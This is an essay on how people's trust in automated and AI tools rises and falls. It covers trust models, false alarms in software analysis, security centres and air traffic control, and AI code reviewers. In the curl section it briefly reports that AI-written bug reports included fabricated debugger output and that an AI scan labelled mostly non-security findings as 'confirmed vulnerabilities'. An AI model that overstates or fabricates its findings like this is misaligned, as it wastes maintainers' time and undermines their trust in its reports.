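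People trusted the supposed expert most, the AI less and the novice least. In all three groups, trust and behaviour showed the same pattern of growth, decline and recovery, and people forgave the AI as readily as they forgave the humans. Some earlier studies had found more support for the schema, and Rieger and colleagues argue that researchers need to consider how expert the human adviser seems. A machine may look infallible compared with a novice but not with a specialist. Some individuals seem unforgiving of automation, but this does not show that people generally are.

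### A model that counts successes and errors

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, turned these patterns into a simple model. It represents a person's trust with a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers determine the curve, and the predicted trust is its average:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

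Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent what the person thought beforehand. Guo and Yang estimate the two starting values and the two fixed amounts separately for each person.

Suppose a user starts with *a* = *b* = 2, so her trust is 0.5. A success adds 1 to *a*, and an error adds 3 to *b*. If the first verdict is wrong, her trust falls to 2/7, or about 0.29. The next table compares ten verdicts that begin with an error and ten that end with one.

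| Verdicts seen | One error, then nine successes | Nine successes, then one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both sequences finish with *a* = 11 and *b* = 5. The model only adds up successes and errors, so their order does not affect the final values as long as the user keeps watching.

The higher trust was before an error, the longer it takes to return to that level. In this example, undoing one error takes 3*a*/*b* successes, where *a* and *b* are the values just before the error. A user whose trust was 0.50 needs three successes to recover, and one whose trust was 0.85 needs 17. Each verdict also moves trust less as evidence accumulates, as Yu and colleagues observed.

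The model can represent the two parts of the perfect automation schema separately. A user with high expectations might start with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80. An error that adds 3 to *b* lowers her trust to 0.62, a slightly smaller drop than the one from 0.50 to 0.29. If she is also an all-or-none thinker, the error might instead add 20 to *b*, which lowers her trust from 0.80 to 0.27. This fits Huber's finding that all-or-none thinking, not high expectations, was associated with large losses of trust.

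Giving errors extra weight has a permanent cost. If a tool is right with probability *r*, a success adds *s* to *a*, and an error adds *e* to *b*, then trust eventually settles at:

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*e*)

For a tool that is right 90% of the time, a user's trust settles at 0.90 if she counts successes and errors equally, but at 0.75 if she counts errors three times as much. In the second case, her trust will never reach 0.90, however long she watches the tool. That lower level might suit her if an error harms her far more than a success helps, but it underestimates how often the tool is right.

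Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had operated four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the model fit best when it gave failures more weight than successes. The model's typical prediction error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a model based on Lee and Moray's.

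The model based these predictions on both the drones' record and each person's trust ratings for the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. When it received only every twenty-fifth rating, its error rose to about 0.09. It also fitted some people badly. One group, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators", reported trust that rose and fell repeatedly. Four others, the "disbelievers", reported very low trust almost throughout, and better performance by the drones would presumably have done little to raise it.

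### When an early error has a lasting effect

Some experiments on early and late errors have found that an early error does lasting damage to trust. This model can't produce that result without a further assumption, such as that the user stops consulting the tool once her trust falls too low.

Suppose the user stops using the tool when her trust falls below 0.3. If the first of ten verdicts is wrong, her trust drops to 0.29 and she stops, so she never sees the nine correct verdicts that would have raised it to 0.69. If the only error comes later, she continues and ends at 0.69. A fixed threshold for quitting is therefore enough to make the first verdict matter far more than the second.

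If a tool is right 90% of the time, about 11% of such users would eventually give up on it, nearly all after the first verdict. The rest would keep using it, and their trust would settle near 0.75. A survey of everyone who had tried the tool would include a small group of firm sceptics who were reporting their experience truthfully.

Experts may give up on a tool sooner. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators used automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control otherwise. A specialist with more confidence in her own judgement would therefore need more trust in the tool to keep using it. If she gave up when her trust fell below 0.4 instead of 0.3, one error in the first two verdicts would be enough to make her stop. About 22% of users like her would eventually abandon the same tool.

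This kind of selective experience tends to correct overestimates of a tool but not underestimates. Someone who thinks too highly of a poor tool keeps using it and soon sees it fail, while someone who thinks too little of a good tool stops using it and gets no further evidence. Opinions of a tool can therefore end up lower, on average, than its record deserves, even if everyone judges what they have seen fairly. The effect should be weaker for tools whose verdicts appear automatically, like software that marks every scan, because a sceptical radiologist still sees the marks.

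A first impression could also last if it changes how the user interprets later verdicts. Suppose she keeps watching, but while her trust is below 0.5 she attributes correct verdicts partly to luck and gives them half the usual weight. After an initial error, she needs six successes instead of three to return to 0.50, and after nine she is at 0.62. If the error came after the nine successes, she would still finish at 0.69. This difference would shrink as she saw more verdicts, whereas a user who has stopped looking may never change her mind.

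Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose a model in which trust has inertia. They compare it to hysteresis in physical materials, in which a change in conditions takes effect only after a delay. If trust works this way, two people who have seen the same number of successes and errors, but in a different order, could trust a tool differently.

Some evidence suggests that people often don't adjust their opinions at all. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Participants did ten trials of each task. After each trial, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future.

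In 67.3% of cases, people did not change their estimate. On average, they changed their estimates about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. When they did change an estimate, the change was close to the amount given by the formula. But leaving out the cases with no change is bound to make the average change look larger, so this result does not show that people reason almost perfectly when they pay attention. People may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider.

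The gap between a person's estimate and the outcome helped predict whether the estimate would change. If people are more likely to notice bigger surprises, a user who expects a tool to be right 80% of the time will notice its errors more than its successes. But a user who has lost trust in the tool will be surprised when it is right, which should help her trust recover if she is still looking at its verdicts. Biswas and colleagues did not test whether an early error changes how people interpret later successes.

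### Curl's change of mind about AI reports

The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl came to distrust AI-written reports and then changed their minds within a few months. Curl has an estimated 30 billion installations, so the maintainers prioritize reports of security flaws over most other work. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the episode in talks and blog posts.

The curl project used to pay $500 to $10,000 for each genuine security flaw, depending on its severity. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Stenberg's estimate that about one report in six was real before AI tools became popular, and that this later fell to one in 20 or 30. A report in May 2025 described an elaborate attack and included output from a debugger, a program for inspecting running software. The debugger output was fake, and the supposedly flawed function did not exist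 in curl. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

The project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. The project banned some of them and publicly shamed others. On 1 February 2026 it ended the payments.

Even then, Stenberg did not distrust AI in general. In the same talk, he said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. He objected to reports from people who had asked a chatbot for a security flaw and sent in the answer without checking it. Distinguishing between these uses is closer to calibrated trust than holding a single opinion of AI.

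By 22 April, when Stenberg published *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the useless reports had almost disappeared. The project was again confirming 15–16% of reports as security flaws, about the same as in 2024 or slightly better. Almost every report now showed signs of AI help, and he called most of them very high quality. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025.

With 15–16% of reports confirmed, about five in six still did not describe a security flaw. But many more of these than before identified an ordinary bug, and a maintainer who fixes a bug because of a report has not wasted her time. Precision therefore depends on whether only security flaws count as real or any real problem does.

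Ending the payments may have discouraged people who were only after money, although Stenberg said in early February that it seemed to have made little difference. When someone asked what the project had done to improve the reports, he replied under the username bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The maintainers therefore thought better of AI-written reports because the reports had improved, not because they had forgiven a tool that kept making the same mistakes.

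Guo and Yang's model would not have predicted such a quick change. Suppose a maintainer starts with *a* = *b* = 2 and reads 30 reports, of which only one is real. With the weights used above, her trust falls to 0.03, and it would take 86 good reports in a row to bring it back to 0.50. In the model, a tool's ability stays the same, so old errors count for ever. Someone with reason to think the tool has changed can sensibly give old errors less weight, or start counting again.

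The maintainers still checked AI verdicts after the reports improved. On 6 May, they received the results of a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model, which had also found bugs in Firefox. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", according to Stenberg's account, which appears alongside his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). He found it amusing that an AI had confirmed its own findings.

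The security team spent several hours on the five "confirmed" findings. One was a genuine flaw of low severity, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The maintainers could not rely on the label "confirmed". But the report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them, so a maintainer who judged the model only by its five headline findings would have underrated it.

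The same thing happened on a larger scale in November, when a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The finding in the last row had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Of all the findings, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% were security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that bugs were labelled as vulnerabilities much too readily. The 11% is not directly comparable with the 15–16% in April, because the project had since tightened its definition of a low-severity flaw.

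The maintainers' opinion may have recovered so quickly because they had to keep reading the reports, though nobody has tested this interpretation. In principle they could have ignored every report that looked AI-written, but Stenberg says that they felt responsible for software used all over the world. Some of them also sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases. If they refuse to register a genuine flaw, someone else can do it through an appeals process. So they were still reading AI-written reports when the reports improved, unlike a user who gives up on a tool after its first error.

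Other explanations are possible. The improvement was large and sudden, and Stenberg had already seen good results from AI tools. Recent reports also often include a way to reproduce the problem, like the Firefox test cases, so maintainers can act on them without trusting the author.

The maintainers can leave the scanning service more easily because they chose to join it. Stenberg wrote in November that they might reconsider taking part if its findings remained so trivial. If they leave, they will no longer see whether it gets better at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

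## Which errors drive experts away in daily work?

Two tools with the same error rate can lose very different numbers of users, because some errors waste more time than others and some go unnoticed. A developer using an automated code reviewer discovers a false alarm soon after she starts checking it, but she discovers a miss only if the bug causes trouble later. By then she may have forgotten that the tool passed the change.

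Developers' complaints fit this pattern. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers on tools that scan code for security flaws. More than two-thirds mentioned false alarms as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poorly presented output, the next most common complaint. These counts measure how often researchers mention a problem, not how much harm it does, and they leave out missed flaws that developers never noticed.

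### Misses and errors on easy cases

A miss that people notice may reduce trust more than a false alarm does. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, 35 university students chose which of five images matched a reference image, saw an automated aid's prediction and then gave a final answer. Their trust fell most when the aid had agreed with a wrong answer, and second most when it had contradicted a right one. Agreeing with a wrong answer is much like a miss, because the tool fails to warn the person about a mistake.

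Errors on easy cases are especially damaging to trust. In two experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that made mistakes on easy trials, difficult trials or both. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. Misses and false alarms on easy trials had similar effects.

Those participants judged the aid as they might judge a person. A colleague who can't spot an obvious bug probably can't spot a subtle one either. That reasoning is unreliable for software, which can find a flaw experts have overlooked for years and still raise an alarm a beginner would dismiss. Experts may be especially likely to make this mistake because more cases are easy for them.

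In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a security analyst describes a recurring false alarm. One of his customers sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes data in SQL, a database language, and attackers try to smuggle such commands into websites. Every sale of the furniture therefore set off an alarm. The analyst thought the alarm rule was poor but said he could not turn it off, presumably because it might also catch a real attack.

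### Google's three failed attempts

Most developers can ignore a tool much more easily than a security analyst can. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which describes the company's practice up to January 2018, says managers typically did not require engineers to use *static analysis*, which inspects code without running it. Google tried three times to make FindBugs, a static analysis tool, part of its developers' normal work.

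In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard.

The team responsible then began picking out the most important warnings and filing bug reports about them. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of these (44%) but fixed only 640 (16%). Many of the warnings described real bugs that were not important enough to fix.

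Finally, the team posted warnings as comments on code submitted for review. This ended in 2011, when Google replaced its review tool. By then developers had lost confidence in the warnings. Each developer could also hide results, so colleagues on the same project saw different warnings. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues report in *Tricorder* that only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line in 2014, and 20 of them ran it only once.

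Google concluded that it should count errors from the developer's point of view. It calls a warning an *effective false positive* if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. A correct warning therefore counts as an error if the developer does not understand it or care about it, while a wrong warning does not count if it prompts her to make the code clearer. Of the warnings reviewed in May 2009, 84% were effective false positives if only a fix counts as action, or 56% if a bug report counts too.

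This measure is better at predicting whether developers will keep using a tool than at showing whether the tool is right. A tool's score gets worse when a developer wrongly dismisses a real bug it found, and improves when she makes a pointless change it suggested.

### Different limits in different places

Google then set stricter limits on effective false positives for warnings that disrupt developers more. The strictest apply to the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. A compiler error stops a developer's work until she fixes it, so Google allows a compiler check only if it produces no effective false positives. The check must also concern correctness and be easy to act on. Google avoids compiler warnings that don't stop the work, because it found that developers ignored them.

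Google allows up to 10% effective false positives in code review, where developers expect to weigh suggestions. One of its engineers chose that number somewhat arbitrarily, but it seemed to satisfy developers and matched the limit used for similar systems elsewhere.

Developers also judged the same kinds of problem differently depending on when they learned of them. In a survey, they said 74% of the issues the compiler flagged were real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use. This is partly reasonable, since testing and review have usually caught the worst bugs by then, and changing working code risks breaking it.

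To monitor the warnings in code review, Google added a "Not useful" button next to each one. Reviewers can click "Please fix" instead, and the author of the code can often apply a suggested fix with one click. Sadowski and colleagues define an analyser's not-useful rate as:

not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

An analyser with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its authors must show progress. If the rate exceeds 25%, Google may switch the analyser off immediately, though it usually works with the authors to fix the problem. In 2014, the rate for one analyser that checks documentation had fallen below 10% when a new bug caused a surge of complaints. Its author used the complaints to trace the bug and released a fix about nine weeks after the bug appeared.

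The formula leaves out warnings that developers ignore without clicking anything, though these are effective false positives by Google's definition. In a later chapter, Google reports an overall effective false-positive rate just below 5%, close to the click-based rate in 2014. If Google also calculated this figure from clicks, the true rate could be much higher.

Silent rejection also hid errors from the people who could fix them. Google originally let each developer suppress results from particular analysers. When it removed that option, many developers complained, and the team learned that its C++ checker had also been running on code in another language, Objective-C, whose developers had been hiding the results rather than reporting them.

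### A correct warning that looked wrong

In 2014 Google introduced a check for a mistake programmers make when using a Java function that inserts values into text wherever they have put a placeholder. Many similar functions accept several kinds of placeholder, such as %d for a whole number and %s for text, but this one accepts only %s. If a programmer wrote one %d and supplied one value, the function would not recognise the placeholder, and the check would warn that there were too many values.

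About once a week, someone reported the warning as wrong, pointing out that the number of placeholders matched the number of values. The warning was right every time, because the function accepts only %s placeholders. The team changed the message to say so, and the reports stopped.

The same thing happened with another analyser, where developers had misread the message in 75% of the bug reports they filed through the review system. Coverity's customers had also dismissed correct reports that they did not understand. Counting such warnings as false positives makes sense if it prompts someone to rewrite the message, but a company that removed the check instead would lose a way to find real bugs.

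### Security analysts who keep checking

Google's experience suggests that experts will abandon a tool if more than a small share of its alarms are useless. Yet many security analysts work with tools that produce a much higher share of useless alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for attacks. Five of the centres were in the UK. The interviewees included analysts, engineers and managers with varying levels of expertise.

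In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed. But only six agreed that intrusion detection systems were inadequate, while seven disagreed. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them".

Most of those alarms were *benign triggers*, in which the tool correctly detects something that is harmless or that the organisation has chosen to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. The analysts did not see these alarms as a fault in the tool, although they still took up time. This distinction may help explain why an earlier study, which Alahmadi and colleagues cite, found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

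Analysts objected more strongly to alarms that came without a reason. One said he could not have much respect for a tool that did not show why it had raised an alarm. Analysts had more respect for alarms from rules they had written for a particular network and that combined several signs of an attack.

Analysts may keep checking alarms even when they are unhappy with the tool. Some worked for outside customers and feared fines or looking incompetent if they failed to report an attack. Unlike Google engineers, they can't abandon a tool, but they can neglect individual alarms. This may have happened at the US retailer Target in 2013. Its security software detected the program that criminals were using to steal customers' card details, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have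 been sceptical of the alarm, but do not show that earlier false alarms were the reason.

More recent evidence suggests that analysts can still recognise real alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 full-time analysts at a European centre assessed six cases based on alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain the alarms correctly.

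Some of the correct judgements may have been guesses, since an analyst who knows that most alarms are false will often be right just by answering "false". The analysts also knew researchers were testing them, and they may be less careful with the hundredth alarm of a night shift.

### Controllers who responded anyway

Air traffic control provides better evidence that false alarms don't always lead people to ignore alerts, because researchers measured what controllers did at work. Controllers' software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false.

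Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true alerts later or less often, as would be expected if false alerts had made them complacent. Controllers had often begun to deal with a conflict before the alert appeared. The study covered five facilities, which is too few to rule out a modest effect, and the facilities may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were.

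In an experiment that Wickens and Colcombe (2007) describe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As the share of false alerts rose, they responded to fewer alerts and did better at the flying task. Ignoring the alerts was therefore partly a sensible use of their attention.

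The difference probably comes from how much each group needed the alerts. Controllers were already watching the traffic, so an alert mostly confirmed or corrected what they thought. The students had another task to do and relied on the alerts to tell them when to look.

Controllers' tolerance may also have limits. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances at facilities handling aircraft en route, and 44% at those near airports. In West African upper airspace, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Controllers learn almost nothing from an alert that is nearly always false, so the results from Wickens's five facilities may not apply there.

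In January 2025, an army helicopter hit a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to The Washington Times (2026), a conflict alert had sounded in the control tower, one of nearly half a dozen that evening. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet but did not issue a formal safety alert. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* reports that investigators thought controllers there had probably become desensitised to near misses.

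The alert was correct and the controller did speak to the helicopter, so false alarms alone do not explain the crash. The US accident investigators at the NTSB (2026) say he was also doing two jobs at once, and they considered the placement of the helicopter route the largest factor. But the desensitisation they describe involved aircraft that had really come close to each other. Correct alerts might also lose their urgency if the danger usually passes without harm.

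### The cost of checking

A simple calculation explains much of the difference between these fields. If each alarm takes *c* minutes to check and a share *p* of alarms are real, then:

checking time per real problem = *c* / *p*

Suppose 10% of a tool's alarms are real and every alarm takes 20 minutes to check. An expert will spend an average of 200 minutes on checks for each real problem she finds. If the tool supplies evidence that cuts each check to 2 minutes, she will spend an average of 20 minutes.

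| Share of alarms that are real | 20 minutes per check | 2 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 10% | 200 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 22 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

A tool whose alarms are wrong nine times in ten but quick to check can take less of an expert's time than one whose alarms are wrong half the time but slow to check. Designers who want experts to tolerate false alarms can therefore make alarms quicker to check as well as reduce the number of false ones.

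Checking is worthwhile if missing a real problem would be worse than spending the time it takes to find one. A successful attack on a company's network can cost far more than the 2,000 minutes of work (about 33 hours) in the top row, so an analyst can sensibly investigate alarms that are 99% false. A controller might need only a few seconds to glance at two aircraft on her screen, and missing a real conflict could kill hundreds of people. Google's developers usually have much less to lose. Most of Google's code runs on its own servers, where engineers can easily replace a faulty version, and many warnings concern minor problems. By Google's own account, the balance may be very different for people who write software for aircraft or medical devices.

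Some software developers also accept many false alarms. Sheridan (2022), in *Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls*, argues from his consulting work that static analysis can be worthwhile even with a very high rate of false alarms. The tool takes developers straight to the suspected defect, saving much of the work of finding it, and they can reject a false alarm quickly. He adds that developers resist this small task more than the effort involved justifies. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, noticed developers working through many false alarms in case any were real. He was unsure what had changed since his student days, but suggested that people had come to value the subtle bugs these tools find.

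The calculation leaves out how much time an expert has. In Alahmadi's survey, some centres received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. At ten seconds per alert, 20 analysts would each need almost 14 hours to check 100,000 alerts. Software combines many of these alerts before analysts see them, but a team can still receive more alarms than it can check. Analysts then have to neglect some, even if every alarm is worth checking and whatever they think of the tool.

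### AI reviewers that comment less

Companies that build AI code reviewers now deliberately miss some bugs to avoid false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI made this choice for its Codex reviewer. They argue that users will bypass a noisy reviewer, however many bugs it can find. A comment is worth posting, in their view, only if this quantity is positive:

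*ps* − *v* − (1 − *p*)*h*

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *s* is what a correct comment saves, *v* is the cost of checking it and *h* is the further harm done by a false alarm. The comment is therefore worth posting if:

*p* > (*v* + *h*) / (*s* + *h*)

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 5 minutes. A comment about a bug that would waste two hours later is worth posting if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. A comment about a flaw that would waste only 12 minutes needs a chance of more than 88%. A comment about a typo that takes as much time to read as it saves is not worth posting, even if it is certainly right.

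OpenAI reports that its engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. In Cynthia's study of open-source projects, developers resolved a similar share of Codex comments (54.8%), though resolving a comment does not always involve changing the code. By Google's definition, nearly half of the comments at OpenAI may be effective false positives, far more than Google's limit of 10%. OpenAI also reports that over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive, but these come only from people who chose to react, just as Google's rate includes only people who clicked. A tool can therefore get mostly positive feedback even when developers don't act on many of its comments.

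The internet company Cloudflare had a similar experience. According to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), its first attempt at AI code review produced vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Easy mistakes like these put experts off. Cloudflare's engineers then split the work among up to seven specialised AI reviewers and told them what not to flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Another model removes duplicates and doubtful findings before developers see them.

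The new system produced about 1.2 findings per review in its first month. If a developer replies that she won't fix a finding, the system treats it as resolved. If she disagrees with a finding, the system evaluates her reasons and either drops it or replies with a counterargument.

A human reviewer can override the system by writing "break glass". Reviewers did this 288 times in the month, on 0.6% of proposed changes, and Cloudflare says this is the figure it is most proud of. But the system is biased towards approval and usually blocks a change only for a critical problem, so most developers had nothing to override. The share of blocked changes that people overrode would be more informative, but Cloudflare does not give it.

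Developers also often cancelled reviews when a model took a long time to respond, because they thought the system had stopped. Cloudflare almost eliminated the problem by adding a message every 30 seconds saying that the model was thinking. As with Google's reworded warning, a clearer message helped where more accurate verdicts would not have.

A tool that misses more bugs can still help developers catch more if they ignore fewer of its comments. Suppose a set of changes contains 20 bugs. Tool A finds 16 of them and raises 64 false alarms, while Tool B finds 12 and raises 8. Developers who check every comment will catch 16 bugs with Tool A and 12 with Tool B. But if they check only half of Tool A's comments, chosen at random, they will catch about 8. Tool B is better whenever developers would check all of its comments but skip more than a quarter of Tool A's. Neither company has published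 the figures needed to tell whether its developers would skip that many.

Designers who make an automated reviewer comment less accept that it will miss more bugs, which also makes it riskier to rely on its silence. Developers who learn that its comments are usually worth reading may assume that a change without comments is safe. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. Cloudflare's automated reviewers regularly have trouble catching bugs that depend on the timing of two operations, so a developer whose change involves such timing should check it herself even if the system approves it.

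## How can a tool be introduced so that experts rely on it rightly?

An organisation can influence how its specialists use a new tool by describing the tool's weaknesses, letting them change its answers or training them on its mistakes. Some of these measures mainly increase trust in the tool, which helps only if the tool deserves it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which these measures improve when they help specialists tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

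### Explaining in advance why an aid errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they thought the aid was trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err prevented this, but it also led them to trust and rely on the aid when they should not have.

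This kind of explanation gives people a reason to forgive errors but no idea how many to expect. Suppose two aids both sometimes mistake shadows for soldiers, but one is right on 90% of slides and the other on 60%. A student who is right on 75% of slides without help should usually defer to the first aid and not the second, but she can't work out which one she has just from knowing about the shadows. Knowing about them would help her more if she looked for a shadow wherever the aid reported a soldier.

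### Letting people adjust the answer

Giving people some control over a tool's output also makes them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could also change the model's forecasts within limits.

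| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| **First study (288 people in a laboratory)** | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| **Second study (816 people online)** | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Being able to move a forecast by only 2 percentiles was about as attractive as being able to move it by 10. Another experiment found a similar increase when the forecasts came from a person, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

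People who could adjust the model made smaller errors overall because more of them used it. The adjustments themselves did little to improve accuracy. In the second round of a third study, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, and those who used it unchanged were off by 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored it were off by 24.5. Participants chose their own method for that round, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

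Giving people control therefore led them to rely more on a good model, but it showed little sign of helping them tell good forecasts from bad ones, and it might also increase reliance on a poor model. None of the three studies tested professional forecasters, who may know things that a model does not. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits on changes could make forecasts worse when forecasters have such knowledge.

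Giving users control may also protect a tool from the effects of early errors. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of an error no longer made a significant difference when users had more say over how to use the predictions. Control is harder to offer when the tool gives a yes-or-no verdict, because a radiologist can't adjust "malignant" by 2 percentiles. The nearest equivalent may be to let her department choose how readily the tool raises an alarm.

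### Practising on failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some. The analysis covered 23 engineering students who operated a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session, so they had some training in the aid's task but were far from professional operators. In a second session, they worked with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended repairs.

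Everyone was told that the aid could fail and that they should check the system themselves. During practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group but failed to report two of the ten for the other.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had seen no failures in practice, 80% didn't notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. Most of the first group noticed a miss only after experiencing one, even though they had been warned. Training with failures is therefore most valuable when the first miss at work could kill someone.

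The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. People who practised with an aid that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. If software developers work the same way, seeing a code-review tool's false alarms will not teach them to look for problems it has missed.

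Even thorough checking doesn't always prevent errors. One in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or novices. That conclusion seems too pessimistic about missed alarms, given how much the training helped with the first missed alarm, but it fits the results for the wrong diagnosis.

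### Apologies, explanations and promises

Other researchers have studied how to restore trust after a tool makes an error. Much of this work on *trust repair* concerns robots that apologise, deny responsibility or promise to do better. The results are mixed, according to *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), a study of 400 people recruited online. Esterwood and Robert suggest this may be partly because people differ in how far they think a robot has a mind. For example, an apology might work better on someone who believes that robots have feelings.

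*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) argues that rebuilding trust is harder than gaining it, because people who feel let down also fear further harm. But in Rieger's X-ray experiment, trust recovered once the support became accurate again, so a tool may be able to regain trust just by performing well while people are still using it.

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity, as research on human relationships does. It treats most algorithmic errors as failures of competence, and recommends explaining the system's limits instead of offering a general acknowledgement. It also warns that explanations can increase misplaced confidence, as happened with Dzindolet's students.

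A tool's apology doesn't help an expert judge whether the next verdict will be right, and a promise to do better helps only if someone has changed the tool. If an automated code reviewer misreads a common pattern, the tool's makers could fix the fault, run the corrected version on the same code and show users the result. Google switches off analysers that produce too many useless warnings, which protects developers from further errors without requiring their forgiveness.

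Experiments on trust repair can mislead if they count any rise in trust as a success. If a tool is as unreliable as its last error suggested, the user was right to trust it less, and an apology that restores her trust makes her decisions worse.

### Testing a tool on live cases in silence

Hospitals can find some of a tool's errors before doctors use it by running a *silent trial*. The tool analyses new patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them do not see its verdicts. Researchers later compare the verdicts with what happened to the patients.

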